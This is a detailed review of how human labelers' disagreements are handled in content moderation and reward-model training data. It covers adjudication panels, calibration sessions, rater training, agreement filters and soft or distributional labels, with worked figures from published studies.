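A 2017 Google study by Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion for grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade the disease on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

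Individually, the specialists identified between 74% and 82% of the cases that the panel finally graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote identified 88%, and discussion added the remaining 12%, or 25 photographs. Across the whole set, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs (6%), 97 of them toward more severe disease.

These figures compare the specialists with their own final consensus, so they can't show how often the consensus was wrong. The specialists also discussed only photographs on which they disagreed, so a mistake that all three made would normally have gone unnoticed. Discussion did reveal that some specialists had used a broader definition of a related condition, macular edema, and the team then rechecked every photograph that might show it.

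Krause and colleagues report that a small set of adjudicated grades allowed them to substantially improve an AI model that grades such photographs. They trained the model's weights on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary labels, not on the adjudicated grades. They used 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades to choose settings such as image resolution.

The new model scored 0.986 at detecting moderate or worse disease and its predecessor scored 0.942, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design. Krause and colleagues did not compare it with an otherwise identical model tuned on majority labels, so it is unknown how much the adjudicated grades contributed. They list the effect of training directly on adjudicated grades as a question for future research.

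Adjudicated labels may still have helped the team choose good settings. In detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images appeared to raise the model's score by only about 0.01 when the researchers measured it against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when they measured it against the consensus. The pattern did not hold for moderate or worse disease, where sharper images alone raised the score by 0.026 against the majority vote and 0.018 against the consensus.

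### Which disputes discussion can settle

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when discussion ends in agreement. They recruited 316 online workers. Some decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, and others decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The researchers put workers into groups of three with one dissenter, although some groups shrank to two when people dropped out. After two rounds of anonymous text chat, each member privately chose a final answer or marked the case "irresolvable".

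Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Workers on the sentence task said a written definition helped them settle disputes. But disputes about sarcasm were not significantly harder to resolve overall.

Discussion also made individual answers more accurate on 25 sentences with known answers. Two smaller groups of workers reconsidered their answers without discussion, one after seeing how others had voted and one without seeing the votes, and neither group improved detectably. This suggests that people benefited from hearing reasons, not just from learning that others disagreed, though these groups had only 26 and 24 members.

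*Cicero*, which trained workers to argue well and let them debate in real time, produced larger gains. On a similar sentence task, it raised accuracy by 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems with less interaction. An earlier version of the paper, *Cicero* (2018), reports that accuracy on a word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

All of these accuracy gains come from tasks with an answer key, which a borderline insult or a goldfish poem doesn't have. Clearer instructions don't resolve every disagreement either. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers revised their guidelines after a pilot of about 50 samples, but five annotators still disagreed on certain boundary cases.

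Discussing a case can produce a guideline even when the case could reasonably be decided either way. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), participants discuss cases where disagreement is the main source of uncertainty, then write a guideline for similar cases. One discussion could therefore improve many later labels, but a poor guideline would make many labels worse.

### Better judgment or deference?

People may agree after a discussion because they were persuaded or because they gave in. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. That doesn't show that their answers were better, because people who have just settled a question together will give the same answer.

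If the dissenter on a panel of three gives in, the company pays for a discussion and gets the same label that a vote would have produced. It may also lose information, because a 2–1 split now looks like a unanimous ruling. Saving the votes from before the discussion prevents that loss.

Schaekermann and colleagues found little sign that dissenters automatically deferred to the majority. Groups that started with a 2–1 split adopted the majority's answer about as often as they did not. However, the groups that did not adopt it include some that never agreed, so the result doesn't show that dissenters often persuaded the majority. The workers were also anonymous and could declare a case irresolvable, which may not be true of a moderator in a meeting with a supervisor.

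Another of their results fits persuasion better than deference. Groups in which one person wrote much more than the others were more likely to agree, and when they agreed on a case with a known answer, they were more likely to be right. Perhaps the talkative member had noticed something and explained it. A plausible example comes from the retina study, where a separate panel of three ophthalmologists voted on the same photographs. Its grades differed from the specialists' consensus 193 times. In 69 of these, the reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that the others can check for themselves once a colleague points it out.

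In cases without such evidence, a company could give the same dispute to several separate groups. If the groups reach the same consensus, it probably reflects something about the case. If each group follows its most confident member, their answers should vary. This could be tested with the public data from Schaekermann and colleagues, which include up to 16 discussions of the same case.

### When a panel is worth the cost

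Discussion is expensive. Schaekermann and colleagues paid $1 for ten independent rulings, or 10 cents each. A worker who completed all four stages earned at least $6, including a $2 completion bonus, for up to ten cases, or at least 60 cents per case. The researchers also discarded 110 of 418 groups because too many members, or the only dissenter, had dropped out. Moderators interviewed by Koshy and colleagues worried about delay as well as extra work. One said a verdict after three days hardly matters because the post is no longer active by then.

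Even panels that simply vote can be a poor use of a training budget. Suppose reviewers split 70–30 on a common kind of post, and a company can afford 27 rulings. If one reviewer rules on each of 27 posts, the minority view gets most of the labels 1.4% of the time. If panels of three rule on nine posts and only their verdicts are stored, this happens 2.7% of the time. Each panel label is more reliable than a single ruling, but there are fewer of them, and they don't record whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

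*Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* similarly found in an experiment that collecting more labels for disputed tweets did not improve a model that predicts whether a tweet is positive or negative.

Panels are more valuable when a single label has a large effect. In a test set, a wrong label can make a good model look bad, and a small set may be enough. Google's specialists adjudicated only 0.22% as many photographs for tuning as were used for training. Rare cases also justify extra rulings, since the data contain few similar cases to offset a wrong label.

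The case for panels is probably strongest for match banks, where one entry can determine what happens to every copy. Without reviewing everything repeatedly, Meta could, for example, require a third opinion on images that resemble political satire. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that the company has invested further in its Dynamic-Multi Review system to reduce wrongful removals. For the Colombian police cartoon, even ten extra rulings before the image entered the bank would have taken far less work than the 215 appeals that followed.

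## Do calibration sessions make reviewers consistent and correct?

Calibration sessions can make reviewers more consistent with each other, and training against an answer key usually moves people's ratings closer to those of experts. Neither makes a ruling correct if the group or the experts have misread the rule. The evidence has large gaps, since the longest follow-up lasted one month and the experiments tested annotators, students and doctors, not content moderators.

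### The calibration cycle

A panel settles a single case, while a calibration session aims to change how reviewers rule on later cases. A full cycle has five steps:

1. Every reviewer rules on the same batch of cases without seeing anyone else's rulings.
2. The team measures agreement, usually with kappa, and lists the disputed cases.
3. The reviewers discuss the disputes.
4. The team revises the guidance wherever the discussion exposed a gap.
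5. The reviewers rule on a fresh batch.

The fresh batch matters because people who have just settled a case together will repeat the answer they agreed on. According to *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026), two rounds are usually enough, although this is based on experience, not an experiment.

In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe such a cycle at Tencent, where five professional annotators compared AI-generated videos. The annotators separately judged 200 pairs, discussed their conflicts and repeated the process until their agreement stabilized. On 1,000 pairs set aside for quality control, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.68 ± 0.03. The team also planted test items at a rate of 5% and discarded the data of any annotator who failed them.

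The discussions may not account for all of the 0.68, since Cheng and colleagues do not give a first-round kappa for comparison. The scoring form probably helped too. Annotators scored each video from 1 to 3 for motion, visual quality and how well it matched the prompt. A formula then gave visual quality half the weight of the other two scores and treated any difference of one point or less as a tie, so two annotators who disagree about whether smooth motion matters more than a sharp picture can still produce the same label.

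OpenAI used a looser arrangement for InstructGPT in 2022. It onboarded labelers, wrote detailed instructions for each task, answered questions in a shared chat room and revised instructions that proved confusing. The labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, but again there is no earlier figure for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the chat room contributed.

### Training reviewers or replacing them

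Agreement can rise because reviewers change how they rule or because the company removes those who disagree. Suppose Dana, who removes every "touch grass" comment, works with two colleagues who each keep nine out of ten. The colleagues agree with each other on 82% of these comments, and each agrees with Dana on 10%, so the average for the three pairs is 34%. The average rises to 82% whether a session persuades Dana to rule as her colleagues do or the company fires her. But if the company fires her, nobody has learned anything, and the rule will still be unclear to the next reviewer with her habit.

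OpenAI combined the two approaches. Before onboarding, it screened applicants partly on how often their judgments matched the researchers', with a flexible cutoff of 75%. The unscreened group had a slightly higher agreement rate, which suggests that the screening did little for consistency.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* also changed both its guidelines and its annotators. As the researchers tightened their guidelines, three annotators' Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.018 on the first practice set to 0.454 on the third. The sharpest rise followed a rule that narrowed which content counted as controversial. The researchers later found that one annotator had produced streaks of off-topic work throughout and left that person out of the final campaign. This change came after the practice sets, so it doesn't explain the rise during practice, though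 the sets may have differed in difficulty. Any agreement figure from the final campaign reflects both the new team and the new rules.

### Old guidance against new

One way to isolate the effect of the guidance is to give each version to people who had no part in writing it. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, did this with reviews of scientific papers. Annotators sorted critical passages by type of lazy objection, such as dismissing a result as unsurprising. Two PhD students used three successive versions of the guidance, and a new group of students then labeled the same passages.

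| Guidance | Passages | Kappa, original students | Kappa, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing conference guidelines | 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| More categories, fuller descriptions | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| The second version plus examples | 50 new ones | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Kappa rose by 0.21 for the original students and by 0.16, about three quarters as much, for the newcomers, who had missed the discussions. This matters to a company that keeps hiring reviewers, because it can give a document to people who missed the discussions.

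The individual steps are less certain. With 50 passages, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so the increase from 0.31 to 0.38 could be due to chance. The largest increase came with a new set of passages, which may have been easier, and practice may also explain some of it.

Practice may not improve agreement much. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in texts, then repeated some of the work after annotating for a while. They were faster the second time, but their agreement, measured by alpha, rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among non-experts.

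Specific wording in the guidelines may also matter. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with teaching experience labeled three batches and discussed their disagreements between batches. Agreement rose on every measure. It rose most on which words to highlight, after the team had rewritten that section of the guidelines. With two annotators and no control group, this evidence is suggestive at best.

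### Frame-of-reference training

The strongest controlled evidence comes from workplace psychology, where researchers train people to rate job performance. In frame-of-reference training, participants learn what good and bad performance look like on each scale and rate a practice case. They then compare their scores with the correct ones, usually set by experts, and discuss the differences. Colleagues who only discuss cases among themselves have no correct scores to compare against, so the group can settle on any standard.

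*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as a 1994 analysis and concluded that the training improves accuracy, though not equally on every measure. The average effect was 0.83 standard deviations in the 1994 analysis and 0.50 in the 2012 one, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.83 puts them ahead of about 80%.

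Even the lower figure may be too high. *Rater training*, a later experiment, reports that past studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier to show an improvement. The experiment used a stricter control group and still found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. That supports having reviewers rule on many cases in a session instead of listening to someone explain the policy.

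Trials with surgeons have been less encouraging. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, but a trial of this size would detect an effect of 0.50 only about 40% of the time, so the result is compatible with the pooled average.

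The review *Rater Training in Medical Education* includes two more inconclusive trials. In one, eight surgeons rated a knot-tying video, and reliability was 0.71 with training and 0.80 without. The training covered common rating errors, a method the review considers less effective. In the other, surgeons who took a longer frame-of-reference course matched the experts 88% of the time, compared with 80% for those who took a shorter one, but the difference was not significant.

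Training can at least teach people what a rating scale means. In the experiment in *Grant Peer Review*, trained reviewers of research proposals were right about the scale's values 74% of the time, compared with 35% for untrained reviewers. Training might also help moderators who don't know how the policy distinguishes an insult from bullying, but they would still have to judge which one a given post is.

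### How long the effect lasts

Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, found that trained raters were still closer to the experts after two weeks without using what they had learned. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues waited a month in two experiments, one with 85 students and one with 42 employees, who watched videos of an office worker and rated the worker's performance on a nine-point scale. The table shows how far, on average, the ratings were from the experts' score.

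| Group | Before | Shortly after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, frame-of-reference training | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Students, no training | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Employees, frame-of-reference training | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Employees, no training | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The gains did not fade within the month, but participants saw rearranged versions of the same performance all three times, so the experiments do not show how well they would have rated a new case. The researchers also assigned people to groups by availability, not at random, and the trained students' ratings were closer to the experts' from the start. When participants rated how much the worker helped colleagues and the organization, frame-of-reference training made no clear difference in either experiment.

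The posts moderators review and the rules they apply both change, so an effect that lasts a month in a laboratory could wear off sooner on the job. A company could check by mixing a few cases with known answers into each reviewer's queue and tracking whether accuracy falls with time since the last session.

### Six of seven reviewers

In the training experiments, a rating counts as accurate if it matches the experts'. If the experts are wrong, effective training teaches reviewers the same mistake. A session without experts can spread a mistake that most reviewers already make to the rest.

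The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) describes three posts that most reviewers judged wrongly. Two mocked a proposed South Carolina law that would have made people who get abortions eligible for the death penalty. One described the bill's sponsors as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion". The third post, from a group opposed to abortion, attributed similar words to supporters of abortion. A classifier flagged all three with low confidence and sent them to human reviewers, who removed them as death threats. After the Board took up the cases, Meta acknowledged that none of the posts broke its rules. The Board did not consider any of them ambiguous.

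Seven reviewers handled the three posts, and six wrongly found a violation. This proportion can't be used to estimate how often reviewers misread such posts, because the users went to the Board only after Meta had rejected their appeals. Each post therefore already had two rulings against it, which accounts for all six errors. The Board said that Meta had not given it enough assurance that the errors were outliers.

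The cases do show how a quality check based on agreement can go wrong. On two of the posts, both reviewers made the same wrong decision. On the third, the reviewer who handled the appeal saw no violation. Meta generally requires two reviews to overturn a decision, so it asked a third reviewer, who sided with the first. A check that looks for disagreement would have flagged only this post, and the reviewer who disagreed with the other two was the only one of the seven across all three posts who was right. In a calibration session, the other six might have persuaded that reviewer they were wrong, and the team's agreement would have improved.

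The Board suggested that the reviewers may have missed the political or linguistic context. Four worked in the Asia Pacific region and three in Central and South Asia, while all the posts came from the United States. Meta also had no specific guidance on abortion-related posts under its policy on violence. More discussion among these seven reviewers would probably not have supplied the missing context, but someone who followed American politics could have done so by attending the session or writing test cases for it. Planted test items like Tencent's would help only if whoever wrote the answers understood the posts.

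It is therefore worth finding out why a reviewer differs from the others before correcting them. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for doctors who observe trainees with patients, warns that assessors often develop personal criteria, which training can reduce but not eliminate. It adds that these criteria can be useful if they are based on good evidence, as when an expert in interviewing patients pays special attention to how a trainee conducts an interview.

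### Recorded reasons

Meta told the Board that it had no further information about why the six reviewers were wrong, because it doesn't require reviewers who handle posts at scale to document their reasons. Its internal analyses nevertheless attributed all three removals to human error "despite correct protocols in place". That explanation is hard to verify without the reviewers' reasons. One reviewer might have clicked the wrong button, another might have taken "kill" literally, and a third might have thought the policy bans any mention of killing. These mistakes would all leave the same record, but only the third reviewer clearly needs a better explanation of the rule.

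A reviewer could give a short, useful reason by selecting the policy clause, marking the words that break it and saying whom the post targets. For the abortion posts, having to name the target might have been enough to reveal the problem, because Meta later found that two of them contained no threat against any target.

Comparing reasons in a calibration session can also reveal disagreements between reviewers who gave the same verdict, before those disagreements produce conflicting labels. Suppose two reviewers remove the clown comment, one because "absolute clown" is an insult and the other because "never leave the house again" sounds like a threat. Their agreement rate on this case is 100%, but they will disagree on the next post that contains only the insult.

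Writing reasons takes time, and people can invent them, as Wu's participants did when they justified choices they had never made. Marking words in the post is probably quicker than writing an explanation and easier for a colleague to check, but neither method shows for certain what led to the ruling.

### Labels made under old guidance

A calibration session changes future rulings but leaves the stored ones as they were. Suppose a classifier's training data contain 900 joking threats that reviewers removed under an old rule. The company then rewrites the rule to allow such jokes and calibrates its reviewers so well that they keep all of the next 100. A classifier that learns the share of removals will still give these posts a score of

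$$\frac{900}{900 + 100} = 0.9$$

With a single cutoff at 0.5, it will keep removing the new rulings until they outnumber the 900 old ones. As with Dana's labels, a random test sample would not reveal the problem, because 90% of its labels for these posts would follow the old rule.

Labelers can produce conflicting labels without anyone making a mistake. OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A very helpful answer containing a false claim could win under the first instruction and lose under the second, so labels from the two stages would conflict if a developer pooled them.

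Agreement rates do not show which version of the guidance is better. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), annotators marked clinical trial outcomes in 360 abstracts under one version of the guidelines and in 140 under a revised version. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.748 under the first version and slightly lower under the second, yet the researchers considered the revisions crucial. Agreement may have dropped because the abstracts came from different collections, but a more accurate rule can also be harder to apply.

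An annotator's own standard can also shift. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective a set of texts was, then scored them again. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. In the first round, no two annotators' scores correlated above 0.24. The researchers seem to have chosen some of these texts because the first scores were far apart, which would exaggerate the improvement in agreement. Even so, pooling both rounds would train a model on two different standards.

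Storing the guidance version with each label makes these conflicts manageable. When the rule on joking threats changes, the company can relabel or drop the old rulings on threats and keep those on spam, which are still valid. Without the version, a conflict between two rulebooks looks the same as a conflict between two reviewers, and the company may call a calibration session for people who already agree.

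## Should contested cases be filtered out or kept as contested?

Dropping contested cases from training data brought almost no benefit in the most direct comparison so far, and it erases the record of where reviewers disagree. Keeping only cases where enough reviewers agree is more useful for test sets, because disputed labels make it hard to tell a better model from a worse one. For training, a company can record how reviewers split on each case, although a model does not automatically learn from this which cases divide people.

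### Items, batches and annotators

An agreement threshold is a minimum level of agreement that data must reach before a company uses it. The company can apply the threshold to single items, whole batches or labelers.

The strictest common rule for items is unanimity. Suppose 70% of reviewers would remove a certain kind of post, and the company keeps a post only if three independent reviewers agree on it. All three choose removal 34.3% of the time and all three choose to keep it 2.7% of the time, so 37% of these posts pass. Of those that pass, 93% carry the majority verdict:

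$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.37} \approx 0.93$$

| Reviewers who hold the majority view | Cases that pass | Passing cases with the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 52% | 98% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 50% | 25% | No majority exists |

The unanimity rule removes far more hard cases than easy ones, as intended. But a quarter of the evenly split cases also pass, and their labels look as reliable as the label on an obvious threat. The rule is also expensive, because even if the company stops work on a post at the first disagreement, it pays for about seven rulings per stored label on the 70–30 posts. Seventy rulings would produce either 70 single-reviewer labels, about 49 of which would match the majority verdict, or ten unanimous labels, about nine of which would match it.

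A batch threshold rejects a whole batch if agreement is too low, but agreement depends on what the batch contains. In the Bluesky study, the same two people agreed on 97% of the random posts and 84% of the posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful. An 85% threshold would have accepted the random posts and rejected the labeled ones, which most needed moderators. A batch can also pass with many disputed items if it has enough easy ones.

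Setting a minimum test score for annotators determines whose rulings count. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between AI-generated images, admits annotators who match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Someone guessing would pass 0.6% of the time, but the sample is so small that someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of all such pairs would still fail 37% of the time. The test also selects for people who share the artists' taste. Filters can target carelessness instead. In a simulation by *Users as Annotators* (2025), dropping inattentive users improved the trained model.

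### Thresholds for taking action

Some thresholds determine what happens to a post rather than whether it enters a dataset. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would require several reviewers in more cases before taking a post down. Under such a rule, the post stays up by default when reviewers disagree.

The effect on training depends on whether the company stores individual rulings or final outcomes. If 70% of reviewers would remove a post and removal requires two to agree, 49% of such posts will be removed. With a cutoff of 0.5, a classifier trained on the individual rulings learns a score of 0.70 and removes all of these posts, while one trained on the outcomes learns 0.49 and keeps them all. The outcome labels already include the extra caution the company meant for human decisions, so anyone who later added a cautious cutoff would apply it twice.

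### Filters in published datasets

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) documents its filter in unusual detail. At least three annotators scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more scored it if those scores were more than two points apart. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two. The team then kept the three scores that agreed most and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, it dropped every pair in which the remaining scores for either answer were more than two points apart.

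The final cut removed about 10% of the samples, and all the filters together excluded about half of all annotations. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and filtered annotators. The final cut alone then raised it to 0.791.

Keeping the three closest scores can make annotators appear to agree when they don't. Suppose the first three annotators give an answer 4, 3 and 1, and the two extra ones give it 4 and 0. The rule keeps 4, 4 and 3, so the record omits the two annotators who found the answer poor. With yes-or-no rulings, even a post that divides people evenly would be recorded as unanimous, because any five reviewers include at least three who agree.

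NVIDIA used a similar rule for a successor dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. They kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if those still differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. They released the pairs that rounded to zero but did not use them to train reward models.

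If the two-point limit applies to the highest and lowest of the three ratings, these rules meant that the reward models trained only on pairs where all three retained annotators preferred the same answer. Annotators who preferred different answers could both be retained only if one chose −1 and the other 1. The three ratings would then average one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero, so the pair would be excluded. Weighted kappa for the dataset is 0.890, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to strict recruitment and quality control. They calculated it after removing the outliers, so it cannot show how much those measures contributed.

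*HPSv3* may be stricter still. Between 9 and 19 people judged each image pair, and the project trained only on pairs with an agreement "confidence" above 95%. If that means the share of annotators who agreed, only unanimous pairs would pass, because even 18 out of 19 is below 95%. A pair on which people in general split 70–30 would then pass about 4% of the time with nine annotators, and less often with more.

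Other teams filter the data they test on. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three PhD students labeled each item. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria for judging them were invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725. The 15% figure covers only the benchmark and doesn't measure disagreement in the training data. For part of that training data, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and three other AI models checked that the labels fitted them. Earlier comparisons suggest that models agree with each other more readily than people do.

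*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences. Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, it developed and tested its model on the 291 in which a participant had called one answer "much better". The model predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without special training. The team left out slight preferences because participants repeated them less reliably, so the model's accuracy on them is unknown.

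Other people may also not share a strong preference, and in that study nobody else judged the same answers. How strongly annotators state a preference may depend on who hired them. In the HelpSteer3 data, annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better", while another vendor's annotators more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors had trained people differently, though the prompts also differed. Filtering out weak preferences would keep more of the first vendor's work, possibly for reasons unrelated to the answers.

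### Do models learn more from undisputed labels?

The case for filtering is that a disputed label teaches the model less and may teach it something wrong. Results from HelpSteer2, a dataset that filtered out contested cases, seem to support this. A reward model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, scored 66.1%. But HelpSteer2 also had stronger answers from more varied models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

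*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports good results from training on only 1,871 examples that passed a filter for the confidence and consistency of several evaluators. It also lists drawbacks, including extra work to prepare the data and slightly less varied answers from the trained model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a chatbot for social conversation, describes a more direct test. Three annotators judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. The team then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all three rulings on every pair, and one randomly chosen ruling per pair. One type of model scored each reply separately, and the other compared the two replies. The table shows how often each model picked the preferred reply.

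| Training data | Separate scores, unanimous test | Separate scores, random-label test | Comparison, unanimous test | Comparison, random-label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 66.8% | 59.0% | 67.1% | 59.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% | 72.9% | 60.6% |
| All rulings | 70.6% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| One random ruling per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% | 72.5% | 60.7% |

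On the unanimous test pairs, models trained on the three training sets scored within 0.8 points of each other. The disputed pairs therefore neither hurt nor helped much, even though removing them left fewer training examples. Paying for three rulings per pair just to discard the disputed pairs would have been poor value here, since one ruling per pair worked about as well with a third of the labeling.

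Filtering the test data made a much bigger difference. Training improved accuracy by about four to six points on the unanimous pairs, but by at most 2.4 points on pairs with one randomly chosen label. If the models did no better than chance on disputed pairs, these figures imply that roughly half of the pairs were disputed. No model can be expected to match a randomly drawn label on disputed pairs more than two thirds of the time. A developer with only single-label test data could easily conclude that training had achieved nothing.

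The paper warns that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. But for another subjective task, deciding whether the chatbot should add a picture nobody had asked for, the team trained only on examples on which annotators agreed. The paper does not compare the result with unfiltered data.

### What a model does with cases it never saw

Filtering removes hard cases from the dataset, but users keep posting similar content. The classifier still has to score those posts based on the cases that remain.

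Filtering out contested cases can lead a classifier to treat a contested kind of comment as settled. Suppose 100 comments contain the phrase "absolute clown". Forty are plain attacks that 95% of reviewers would remove, and 60 are ambiguous and divide reviewers evenly. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart. Trained on one ruling per comment, it gives them all a score of 0.68, and because scores between 0.1 and 0.9 go to a person, reviewers see every such comment. If the company instead trains only on comments on which five reviewers agree, it keeps about 31 of the attacks but only about four of the ambiguous comments. Removals then make up about 95% of the labels, which pushes the score above 0.9, and the software removes every later comment with the phrase without human review.

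Filtering out contested cases also reduces the share of minority views in the training data. Suppose 20% of reviewers would keep a post because they recognize that a group has reclaimed a word in it, while the other 80% would remove it. The minority view makes up 20% of single rulings, but only 1.5% of the labels left if panels of three must agree unanimously. If the people who know the word's current use mostly belong to the group, the company has filtered out most of the rulings from the reviewers best placed to judge it.

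Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that choosing a single winner has a similar effect even when several answers are acceptable. For example, the question of when Malaysia became independent can be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants judged each one. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

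That percentage is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The figure does show that people often find several answers good enough. If they had to pick the best one, they may well disagree, and an agreement filter would then discard the prompt as unreliable even though nobody had objected to either answer.

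Chua and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and others, which found that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. A unanimity filter under-represents minority views more than a majority vote does. In the example of the reclaimed word, a majority vote among three reviewers would still give the minority's verdict about 10% of the time.

### Soft labels

A company can keep a contested case by storing the split. A soft label of 0.7 means that 70% of the reviewers chose removal or preferred answer A. Training then uses the same formula as for ordinary labels, with the fraction in place of a 1 or a 0:

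$$\text{loss} = -\left[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here *c* is the soft label and *p* is the model's prediction. The loss is smallest when *p* equals *c*, so training moves the prediction toward 0.7 rather than toward certainty.

If every case has the same number of rulings, this is mathematically the same as entering each ruling as a separate label. That is a reason to expect less from it, because Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models trained on separate labels still could not tell contested pairs from agreed ones. The extra rulings also did not make those models more accurate. On MultiPref, the model trained on all rulings predicted individual annotators' choices 64.8% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the model trained on combined labels.

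The accuracy of a soft label also depends on how many rulings it is based on. With three reviewers, a case that would split a larger pool 70–30 gets a label of 0 or 1 37% of the time, the same share that passes the unanimity rule. Because a soft label from three people is a rough estimate, a company should store the number of rulings as well as the fraction.

An ordinary reward model also can't distinguish divided opinion from indifference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that it can express a 50–50 split only by giving both answers the same score. It would do the same for two nearly identical answers. A developer might want to treat these cases differently, for example by having the model ask the user what they meant only when the answers divide people.

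### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version, by Zhang and colleagues, predicts an average score and a standard deviation, which measures how far people's scores would typically lie from the average. A bland answer and a joke that some people love and others hate might both get an average of 3, but the joke would get a larger standard deviation.

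From the average and spread it predicts for each answer's score, the model calculates how often annotators should rule a pair a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. A gap of less than half a point between the two answers counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the predicted shares closer to the annotators' actual rulings. Zhang and colleagues flag a pair as contested when the two averages are close and the spreads are wide. In another version, the model predicts what share of people would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and the team looks for answers likely to get both 1s and 5s.

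They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
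| Share of people giving each score | Not tested | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this as an improvement of 0.16. The ordinary models started slightly below chance, so part of that gain only brings the method up to chance. The best result, 0.648, means the method ranks the two pairs correctly about 65% of the time. The model that predicts an average and a spread was as accurate as the ordinary one at predicting which answer people preferred.

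In HelpSteer2, people strongly preferred opposite answers in 15% of pairs. If a developer flagged the 15% that looked most contested, an AUROC of 0.648 would mean that roughly 27% of the flagged pairs were contested (assuming that the model's measure follows a bell curve for both contested and uncontested pairs). That would help the developer decide where to buy second opinions, but it is too inaccurate for deciding which pairs to delete, since most of the flagged pairs would be uncontested.

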